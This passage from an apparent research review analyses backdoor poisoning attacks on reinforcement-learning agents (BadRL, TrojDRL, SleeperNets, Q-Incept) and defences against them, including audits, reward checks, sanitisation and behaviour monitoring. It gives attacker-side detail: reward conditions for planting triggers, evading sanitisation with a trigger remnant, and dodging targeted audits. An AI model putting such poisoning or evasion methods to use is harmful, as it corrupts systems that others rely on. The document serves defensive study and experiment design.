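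The original BadRL experiments don't show that selection helps on its own. On Breakout, at a poisoning rate of 0.003%, BadRL with an untuned trigger succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 27% for TrojDRL. The two tests used different states and results varied a lot between runs, so the gap is only weak evidence that selection didn't help.

### Q-Incept without relabelling

Q-Incept ranks steps by how well the agent's action turned out, and Rathbun and colleagues present this way of choosing steps as part of why the attack works. They also tested a version that used the same ranking and reward rule but never relabelled an action as the target action. On CAGE-2 at a poisoning rate of 1%, its success rate stayed below 5%, compared with 93% for the full attack. They conclude that relabelling matters more to the attack than the choice of steps or the rewards.

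The table sets this result beside those of the other attacks on the same task at the same poisoning rate.

| | Steps chosen by score | Steps chosen without the score |
|---|---|---|
| With relabelling | 93% | Not part of this comparison |
| Without relabelling | Below 5% | 0.1% (SleeperNets), 5.6% (TrojDRL) |

Without relabelling, choosing steps by score worked no better than TrojDRL's even spacing. But this may be partly because the attacker had almost no examples of the target action to reward, which relabelling would have supplied. The target action on CAGE-2, doing nothing, is always a poor choice, so a well-trained agent rarely takes it.

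The experiment can't show how much the sampling adds to an attack that does relabel. Measuring this would require a version that draws steps at random and still relabels those with a positive score. That version would use more of its poisoning budget on routine steps, where the agent did only slightly better than average. It might need more poisoned steps than Q-Incept, or it might work just as well.

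Results at lower poisoning rates don't suggest that Q-Incept's selection greatly reduces the number of timesteps an attacker has to poison. On Q\*bert, Rathbun and colleagues found that Q-Incept's success rate was 98% at a poisoning rate of 0.03% but 21% at 0.01%. With a budget of 0.03%, SleeperNets had reached 100% on the same game and the weak version of TrojDRL 98%, both without selection. However, those attacks could use rewards outside the game's normal range, which Q-Incept couldn't do. Its selection and relabelling may therefore have made up for smaller rewards instead of reducing the number of poisoned timesteps.

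### Two ways to measure attack success

In the six-task comparison, Rathbun and colleagues also held BadRL to a standard it wasn't designed to meet. They measured success over every state in an episode, while Cui and colleagues counted only the states that BadRL selected for the trigger.

The two tests can rank the same agents in opposite orders. This could happen if one agent in the paddle game obeys the trigger only at the last moment and another obeys it at all times except the last moment. The table assumes that obeying the trigger doesn't change how many steps an episode spends in each kind of state.

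| | Obeys only at the last moment | Obeys at every other step |
|---|---|---|
| ASR over every state | 1% | 99% |
| ASR at the last moment | 100% | 0% |
| Return lost, trigger at the last moment only | 8 | 0 |
| Return lost, trigger at every step | 8 | 22.5 |

An attacker who can show the trigger only once would much prefer the agent that scores 1% on the first test. BadRL's purpose is close to this attacker's, since its formal objective is to minimize the agent's return when the attacker shows the trigger. Cui and colleagues argue that success rate isn't enough to judge a backdoor in reinforcement learning, because the attacker also cares how much reward the agent loses. Rathbun and colleagues compared the attacks by success rate and clean return, so their results don't show which attack would do the most damage.

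The choice of test can't explain every poor result, though. BadRL scored 99% across all states on Breakout, so a backdoor trained in selected states can also work in the others. On highway merging, BadRL scored 0.2%. If the backdoor had worked in all the selected states, those states could make up at most one step in 500. Rathbun and colleagues do describe them as very few, so the backdoor may have worked in those states or failed everywhere.

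Another drawback of testing every state is that a normal agent sometimes takes the target action anyway. On Car Racing, the target action was to turn right, and several unsuccessful versions of all three attacks scored between 18% and 23%. Those scores may just reflect how often an unpoisoned agent turns right. Measuring that rate would show how much of each score comes from the backdoor. Attack-value selection largely avoids this problem because it favours states where the target action is a bad mistake.

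### Why damaging states need larger rewards

Rathbun and colleagues suggest that BadRL without its tuned trigger does worse than TrojDRL because the states it picks are the hardest to poison. The arithmetic of fixed rewards supports them. Suppose the attacker sets the reward to +c for the target action and −c for the agent's normal action. Write V_target and V_normal for the values of the states that the two actions lead to. In the triggered state, the actions are then worth:

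target action: c + γV_target

normal action: −c + γV_normal

The target action looks better only if

2c > γ(V_normal − V_target)

The right-hand side is the future reward that the agent gives up by obeying. In the paddle game, staying still reduces only future reward, and c = 1 is large enough except at the last moment, when c would have to be more than 4.

Attack value can differ from future cost because it also includes the immediate reward that the agent gives up, which the attacker overwrites. If the target action gave up an immediate reward of 8 but led to the same next state, its attack value would be 8 and c = 1 would still be enough. BadRL's rule doesn't limit future cost. An attacker with fixed rewards might do better to consider only states whose future cost is below 2c and rank those by attack value. In the paddle game, this alternative would pick the nine steps when the ball is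 near.

The results with two reward sizes partly fit this explanation. On Breakout, Rathbun and colleagues raised the reward size c from 1 to 5, and BadRL's success rate rose from 41% to 99%. TrojDRL's was already 98.5% with the smaller reward, as would be expected if its evenly spaced steps mostly fell where the agent gave up little by obeying. On Q\*bert, the same change raised BadRL from 15% to 47% and TrojDRL from 88% to 98%. But on Car Racing, BadRL did worse with the larger reward.

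Larger fixed rewards won't work everywhere. Rathbun and colleagues prove that for any c, there is an environment in which the attack fails. In their version of the tiny environment described earlier, where the target action ends the episode, refusing it earns the agent c at every later step. Raising c therefore also raises what the agent gives up by obeying, and the attack fails whenever γ is above two-thirds. (They put the threshold at one half, because their formula doesn't discount the first of the later rewards.)

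SleeperNets avoids the problem by cancelling later rewards. The condition becomes

2c > (1 − α)γ(V_normal − V_target)

When α is 1, the right-hand side is zero, so any positive c is enough in any state. At the last moment in the paddle game, with c = 1, α must be more than 0.75. Q-Incept's relabelling also removes the loss of future reward from the poisoned record.

States where the target action is damaging may also be hard to poison because a competent agent rarely takes that action there, so an attacker who doesn't override or relabel actions has few chances to reward it. Evenly spaced steps include more states where the target action is harmless, and the agent is more likely to try it there by chance.

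The condition doesn't explain everything, because BadRL with its tuned trigger reached 100% success in damaging states on four Atari games with small rewards. One wrong move may do less harm in those games than in the paddle game. In Breakout, for example, a player who misses the ball loses a life but can keep scoring with the next one. The network may also have learned the response in easier states early in training and carried it over to harder ones.

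### Experiments that changed only the selection rule

Selecting which steps to poison can make an attack much more effective. Two experiments from 2026 compared poisoning ranked steps with poisoning random ones, keeping the rest of the attack the same. Ranking raised DGBA's success rate by 32 points and made CS-GBA's trigger more damaging in almost every comparison.

Neither experiment tested attack value, and the DGBA result may not apply to attacks that work through rewards. DGBA trains the policy directly to produce the target action on triggered images, so it can teach that action even if taking it would reduce the agent's future reward. Selection may be more useful when the attacker doesn't have to overcome that loss.

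### A fair test

A fair test of attack-value selection would change only the choice of steps. Researchers could set it up as follows:

1. Use the same trigger in every version of the attack. If they tune it, they should tune it on a random sample of states, so that it doesn't favour one selection rule.
2. Compare three ways of choosing steps: at random, by highest attack value and by lowest attack value. The last would show whether the ranking itself matters, or whether any narrow set of states has the same effect.
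3. Run each version with fixed rewards of plus or minus c, and again with rewards that cancel everything the agent earned afterwards.
4. Override the agent's action on half of the poisoned steps in every version, so that each contains the same number of examples of the target action.
5. Match the number and timing of poisoned steps. If the highest-value version poisons two steps in its 500th episode, the others should poison two steps in theirs. Poisoning shouldn't stop early when the backdoor works.
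6. Set the budget low enough that random steps succeed only about half the time, so that selection has room to help or hurt.

The researchers would then test every agent on the same recorded states. They would report the success rate over all the states and over those with high attack values, along with the same rates for an unpoisoned agent. They should also measure each agent's clean return, and the return it loses when they show every agent the trigger the same number of times at high-value moments.

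If the main obstacle is the future reward an agent loses by obeying the trigger, poisoning the steps with the highest attack values should do worse than poisoning random steps when the poisoned rewards are fixed, but not when they are adjusted to cancel that loss. If it still does worse over all states with adjusted rewards, the more likely reason is that the attacker has poisoned too narrow a range of states. It might even do worse over all states but better in the high-value ones. An attacker who controls when the trigger appears would then have a reason to use it, but other attackers would do better with random steps.

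The test would need many more training runs than the three or five per setting in the experiments on SleeperNets, BadRL and Q-Incept. Suppose success rates have a standard deviation of 45 points between runs, close to the figures for Car Racing. An 80% chance of detecting a 30-point difference between two versions at the usual 5% significance level would then require about 35 runs of each. Combining three selection rules with two reward rules gives six versions, or 210 runs for one task. This may be feasible on simpler tasks, since Rathbun and colleagues report that many of their experiments could finish within a few hours on an ordinary processor.

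## What selective poisoning means for detection

If choosing steps well lets an attacker alter fewer of them, a defender has fewer to find. Cui and colleagues expect victims to inspect their agents' observations regularly, and argue that sparse poisoning makes an inspection less likely to turn up an altered one. Their argument assumes that the defender doesn't know where to look, but a selection rule gathers the altered steps in places that a defender may be able to predict.

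### The arithmetic of an audit

Suppose an attacker poisons 300 steps in a run of 10 million, a rate of 0.003%, and a defender inspects 10,000 steps chosen at random. Each poisoned step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing in the sample, so the defender finds 0.3 of them on average. The chance of finding at least one is:

1 − (1 − 0.001)³⁰⁰ ≈ 26%

At TrojDRL's rate of 0.025%, the run would contain 2,500 poisoned steps and the chance would be 92%.

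Now suppose that all 300 poisoned steps lie in the 1% of steps with the highest attack value, where the target action reduces the agent's return most. If the defender draws the 10,000 steps from that 1%, each poisoned step has a 1 in 10 chance of landing in the sample. The defender finds about 30, and the chance of missing all 300 is less than one in a trillion. Sampling 1,000 steps from the top 1% would give a 95% chance of finding at least one poisoned step, while a defender sampling from the whole run would need about 100,000 steps for the same chance.

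Poisoning 300 steps within 1% of a run takes fewer poisoned steps than spreading 2,500 evenly across the whole run, but it makes them about 12 times as dense within that 1%. A defender who knows where to look can therefore find them more easily.

Q-Incept's weighted random draw concentrates the poisoned steps less. In the earlier example of a 1,000-step episode, the ten highest-scoring steps received about 17% of first draws. At that share, about 51 of the 300 poisoned steps would lie in the top 1%, and the audit would find about five. But Q-Incept mostly needed much higher poisoning rates. At 0.1%, a random audit of 10,000 steps would find ten poisoned steps on average, so the defender wouldn't need to rank the steps.

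### What the defender has to know

These figures assume that the defender recognises every altered step. A defender who notices only one in ten would still have a 95% chance of finding at least one in the top 1%, compared with 3% in a random audit. False alarms are a bigger problem. If the defender wrongly flags 1% of clean steps, either audit produces about 100 false alarms. The targeted audit also finds about 30 altered steps, while the random audit usually finds none.

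Some triggers make an altered step easy to recognise, such as a grey square on an Atari screen. But if the environment can produce the trigger pattern by itself, the defender would have to notice instead that the recorded action or reward is wrong.

The defender also doesn't know the target action, which affects the attack value used to rank the steps. The defender could therefore rank the steps separately for each possible target action. Breakout has four actions, so the defender could inspect the top 2,500 steps on each of four lists. Inspecting the list for the true target action would turn up 7.5 poisoned steps on average, with a more than 99.9% chance of finding at least one.

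The ranking doesn't have to be accurate. If only 10% of the poisoned steps fall in the defender's top 1%, an audit of 10,000 steps from that 1% still has a 96% chance of finding at least one poisoned step. The audit can therefore still work if some poisoned steps rank lower, as may happen with those that BadRL poisons early in training, which rank highly at the time but may not do so over the whole run.

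A systematic error would be worse, and a defender who estimates values from the poisoned record could make one. In the idealised attack by Rathbun and colleagues, the target action is the best one in every triggered state, so a value network that learned this would give those states an attack value of zero. At the last moment in the paddle game, the estimate would fall from 8 to 0 on exactly the steps that carry the trigger, and those steps would drop to the bottom of the list. A few hundred examples can be enough to teach the victim's network the backdoor, so they might also be enough to mislead the defender's value network.

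A defender with a clean simulator could avoid this by learning the values there, as BadRL's attacker does. The defender could also rank each step by the attack values of the steps just before and after it, which are probably clean when poisoning is sparse.

### An attacker who expects the audit

An attacker who knows about the ranking can avoid the top of it. The table shows how many of the 300 poisoned steps a defender finds on average by inspecting 10,000 steps, with the chance of finding at least one in brackets.

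| Where the poisoned steps are | Audit of the whole run | Audit of the top 1% | Half the audit in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placed at random | 0.3 (26%) | 0.3 (26%) | 0.3 (26%) |
| All in the top 1% | 0.3 (26%) | 30 (almost certain) | 15 (almost certain) |
| None in the top 1% | 0.3 (26%) | 0 (0%) | 0.15 (14%) |

Auditing the top 1% of steps works as well as auditing the whole run when the attacker poisons steps at random. It fails only if the attacker deliberately avoids those top steps, and splitting the audit limits that risk.

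A targeted audit may catch attackers who choose steps as BadRL does but miss those who know about the audit and poison other steps. Avoiding the audited steps may weaken the attack only slightly, since SleeperNets succeeded with randomly chosen steps and the attacker can still use the trigger after deployment in states where it does damage.

### Checking every reward

Some checks take little enough computation to run on every step, so sparse poisoning is no harder for them to catch. Rathbun and colleagues describe a rule that flags any reward outside the environment's natural range. On Q\*bert, where rewards run from 0 to 1, unrestricted versions of SleeperNets and TrojDRL inserted rewards as high as 6 and as low as −5. If the defender knows the true range, the rule catches such rewards and never flags a clean step. A defender who infers the range from the poisoned data would count the altered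 rewards as normal.

The same rule should catch BadRL on Q\*bert, even at a poisoning rate of 0.002%, because BadRL gives a negative reward on about half of its poisoned steps and Q\*bert never gives one. The rule would miss BadRL's rewards on Pong, where losing a point already gives −1.

The rule doesn't use the trigger or the state, so the attacker's choice of which steps to poison doesn't directly affect detection. It can affect detection indirectly, because damaging states require larger fixed rewards, which can fall outside the normal range.

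Q-Incept passes a reward-range check because it uses only the highest and lowest rewards seen so far. A stricter check would recompute each step's correct reward. If the agent earned 0 on a Q\*bert step and the attacker changed this to 1, the new reward is within the range but wrong. To detect the change, the defender needs the reward function and a trustworthy record of what happened at that step.

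### Defences that look for the trigger

Wang and colleagues published Neural Cleanse in 2019 for image classifiers. It examines the trained network rather than the training data, searching for a small pattern that makes the network give the same output whatever else the image shows. When Cui and colleagues ran it on a Breakout agent poisoned with BadRL, it returned candidate triggers at (23, 11) and (57, 46), but the real trigger was at (32, 28). They found similar failures on other games.

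They credit their tuned trigger, which makes the poisoned network behave much like a clean one. But they don't report testing the same agents with a plain trigger, which would show whether tuning made the difference. *BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) found that Neural Cleanse also did badly against TrojDRL's plain trigger. The table shows the average return per episode and includes subspace sanitisation, a defence that Bharti and colleagues published in 2022. Dashes mark combinations without a result.

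| Game | No trigger, no defence | Trigger, no defence | Trigger, Neural Cleanse | Trigger, subspace sanitisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 445 | 33 | 23 | 221 |
| Space Invaders | 722 | 114 | 397 | 429 |
| Seaquest | 1,663 | 141 | – | 825 |
| Pong | 16.9 | 2.1 | 0.1 | – |

Against BadRL, Neural Cleanse helped only on Space Invaders. Since it can also fail when the attacker doesn't select states at all, its failure on the other games is poor evidence that selection hides a backdoor. Selection could still make detection harder if the agent responds to the trigger only in a few kinds of state, because a search over ordinary screens might then find no pattern that works on most of them.

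Subspace sanitisation tries to remove the trigger from what the agent sees. The defender collects clean observations and uses singular value decomposition, a standard matrix method, to find the directions in which they vary most. Each new observation is then projected onto those directions:

cleaned observation = average + projection of (observation − average)

If two sensors always show equal readings in normal use, such as (3, 3) or (5, 5), normal observations vary only along the line where the readings are equal. If a trigger changes (5, 5) to (7, 3), projection onto this line restores (5, 5). If the trigger changes it to (7, 7), the projection leaves it unchanged because it looks like a normal observation. If the trigger changes it to (7, 5), the projection gives (6, 6), which removes only part of the trigger.

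Bharti and colleagues had shown that the method works against TrojDRL, but it didn't stop BadRL. When Cui and colleagues applied it with the recommended 32,768 clean observations, the attack success rate stayed at 100%. They again attribute this to the tuned trigger, which changes the observation very little.

Against Q-Incept on Q\*bert, the defence at first cut the attack's success rate to 18% while keeping the agent's return high. Rathbun and colleagues then found that part of the trigger remained in the corner of the cleaned images. An attacker can run the same cleaning procedure in advance and train the agent to respond to this remnant. After deployment, the attacker shows the original trigger, and the defence reduces it to the remnant. With this change, no setting of the defence gave both a low success rate and a high return. The attacker had changed only the trigger and still chose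 which steps to poison in the same way.

### Sanitisation against four attacks

*ORAN-DEFEND* gives the most direct evidence on whether the choice of steps affects sanitisation, because it tests the method against versions of TrojDRL, SleeperNets, BadRL and Q-Incept. Its version of BadRL poisons a fixed share of steps, choosing those with the highest attack values. The agents manage a mobile network. They observe eight measurements, such as signal strength and download speed, over 20 timesteps, and choose whether to maintain or degrade the service. The defender learns 20 safe directions from 2,048 clean observations.

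In the main test, the defence restored all of the lost return against each of the four attacks. This result is less impressive because the researchers had first removed the part of the trigger that lay along the safe directions, leaving only the part that a projection onto those directions removes.

They then used triggers without this restriction. For each trigger, they divided the length of the part outside the safe directions by the trigger's total length. In the two-sensor example, this share is 100% for the trigger that produces (7, 3), 71% for (7, 5) and 0% for (7, 7).

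| Attack | Share of trigger outside the safe directions | Lost return recovered |
|---|---|---|
| BadRL | 98.5% | 100% |
| SleeperNets | 67.4% | 22.1% |
| Q-Incept | 45.2% | 0.1% |
| TrojDRL | 36.0% | 0% |

The defence fully stopped only the attack that selects damaging states. The researchers attribute this to the attack's trigger, a sparse patch that lay almost entirely outside the safe directions. Four attacks are too few to establish how recovery depends on the share of the trigger outside those directions, but the result fits the algebra of projection, which does not depend on the choice of training steps. BadRL defeated the same kind of defence on Atari with a different trigger, although the tasks also differed.

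An autoencoder, a neural network trained to reconstruct clean observations, did much better on the unrestricted triggers. It recovered at least 94% of the lost return against every attack. It can model nonlinear relationships between measurements, so it can remove triggers that a projection leaves in place.

Both methods need clean data. When 10% of the observations used to learn the safe directions were contaminated, recovery against BadRL fell from 99.9% to zero, because the defence had learned to treat the trigger as normal. Sparse poisoning would help the defender here. If a defender drew 2,048 observations at random from a training record with a poisoning rate of 0.003%, the chance that none contained the trigger would be 94%.

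### Watching the agent's behaviour

Yu and colleagues ignore both the trigger and the training data. Their defence, BehaviorGuard, watches the probabilities that the agent assigns to its actions and scores each step by how unusual they are:

score = ½ × sum over actions of ((*p* − μ) / σ)²

Here *p* is the action's probability at this step, and μ and σ are its average and standard deviation in clean runs. (The full formula adds a small constant to σ to avoid dividing by zero.) Suppose an agent's average probability is 0.2 for staying still and 0.8 for moving right, both with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the probabilities at a step are 0.3 for staying still and 0.7 for moving right, the score is 1. If they are 0.9 and 0.1, the score is 49.

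The defence starts intervening after five consecutive steps score above the 95th percentile for clean steps. While scores stay high, it replaces the agent's action with 50% probability at each step, using the most common action at the same point in clean runs.

Against TrojDRL, this defence raised the return with the trigger present from 33 to 518 on Breakout and from 141 to 1,656 on Seaquest. It also restored clean-level performance against a restricted-reward attack modelled on Q-Incept. The Breakout return is higher than the agent's 445 without a trigger, which is surprising because the defence chooses replacement actions based on time, regardless of the ball's position. However, returns varied by more than 100 points between episodes, so the excess may mean little.

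Yu and colleagues didn't test their defence against BadRL, and the five-step rule may work poorly against it. BadRL's trigger appeared on only about one Breakout step in 200. If those steps are isolated, they can't produce five high scores in a row, so the defence won't intervene. Intervening after a single high score would catch more of them, but it would also replace about 2.5% of the agent's actions in clean play. Yu and colleagues consider the method more reliable against sustained changes in behaviour than against isolated ones.

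The defence can also flag a whole run as suspicious from its average score and its share of steps with rare scores. Yu and colleagues argue that backdoored agents behave slightly differently even when no trigger appears, so the defence might catch a BadRL agent without seeing its trigger. They report that the method separated clean from backdoored agents well on all four Atari games. But an attack that poisons very few steps may change ordinary behaviour less, and the experiments don't vary the poisoning rate or the selection rule. The defender also needs a clean baseline, which someone who has downloaded a single suspect agent may not have. Yu and colleagues leave it to future work to study attackers who deliberately minimise these changes.

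### Using the attacker's own score

None of these defences uses an attacker's selection score to decide where to look. *ORAN-DEFEND* includes BadRL's scoring rule, but only to simulate the attack. To test a targeted audit like the one described above, researchers would need to poison a training record, rank its steps with independently learned values and count how many altered steps an inspector finds.

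Attack value could also help defenders after deployment, when the attacker wants to show the trigger at the most damaging moments. Running 1,000 test episodes took Yu and colleagues about 14 minutes without a defence and 77 minutes with subspace sanitisation. Sanitising only the 1% of observations with the highest attack value would cut the extra hour to less than a minute, excluding the time needed to compute those values. But sanitisation can make the agent misread clean observations. It cut the return on Breakout from 445 to 212 when no trigger was present, and a wrong action can do the most damage in the states with the highest attack value.

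### Protecting the training record

Rathbun and colleagues advise developers to isolate their training systems to make them hard for attackers to reach. Developers could also make tampering detectable. The simulator could cryptographically sign each observation and reward as it produces them, and the learning algorithm could check the signatures before using the data. The agent would need to sign each of its actions in the same way.

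This check would expose an outer-loop attacker who rewrites finished episodes, including one who relabels actions as Q-Incept does. It would also expose an inner-loop attacker who draws a trigger on an observation between the simulator and the agent. Because the check covers every step, altering 300 steps would be no safer for the attacker than altering 300,000, and choosing the steps carefully wouldn't help. The defender also wouldn't have to estimate values or recognise a trigger.

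An attacker who controls the training machine could sign false data unless the signing keys are kept elsewhere. A doctored simulator, like the one Rathbun and colleagues studied in 2026, would produce triggered observations with valid signatures. A company that buys a finished agent usually has no training record to check. *ORAN-DEFEND* and BehaviorGuard address this situation.
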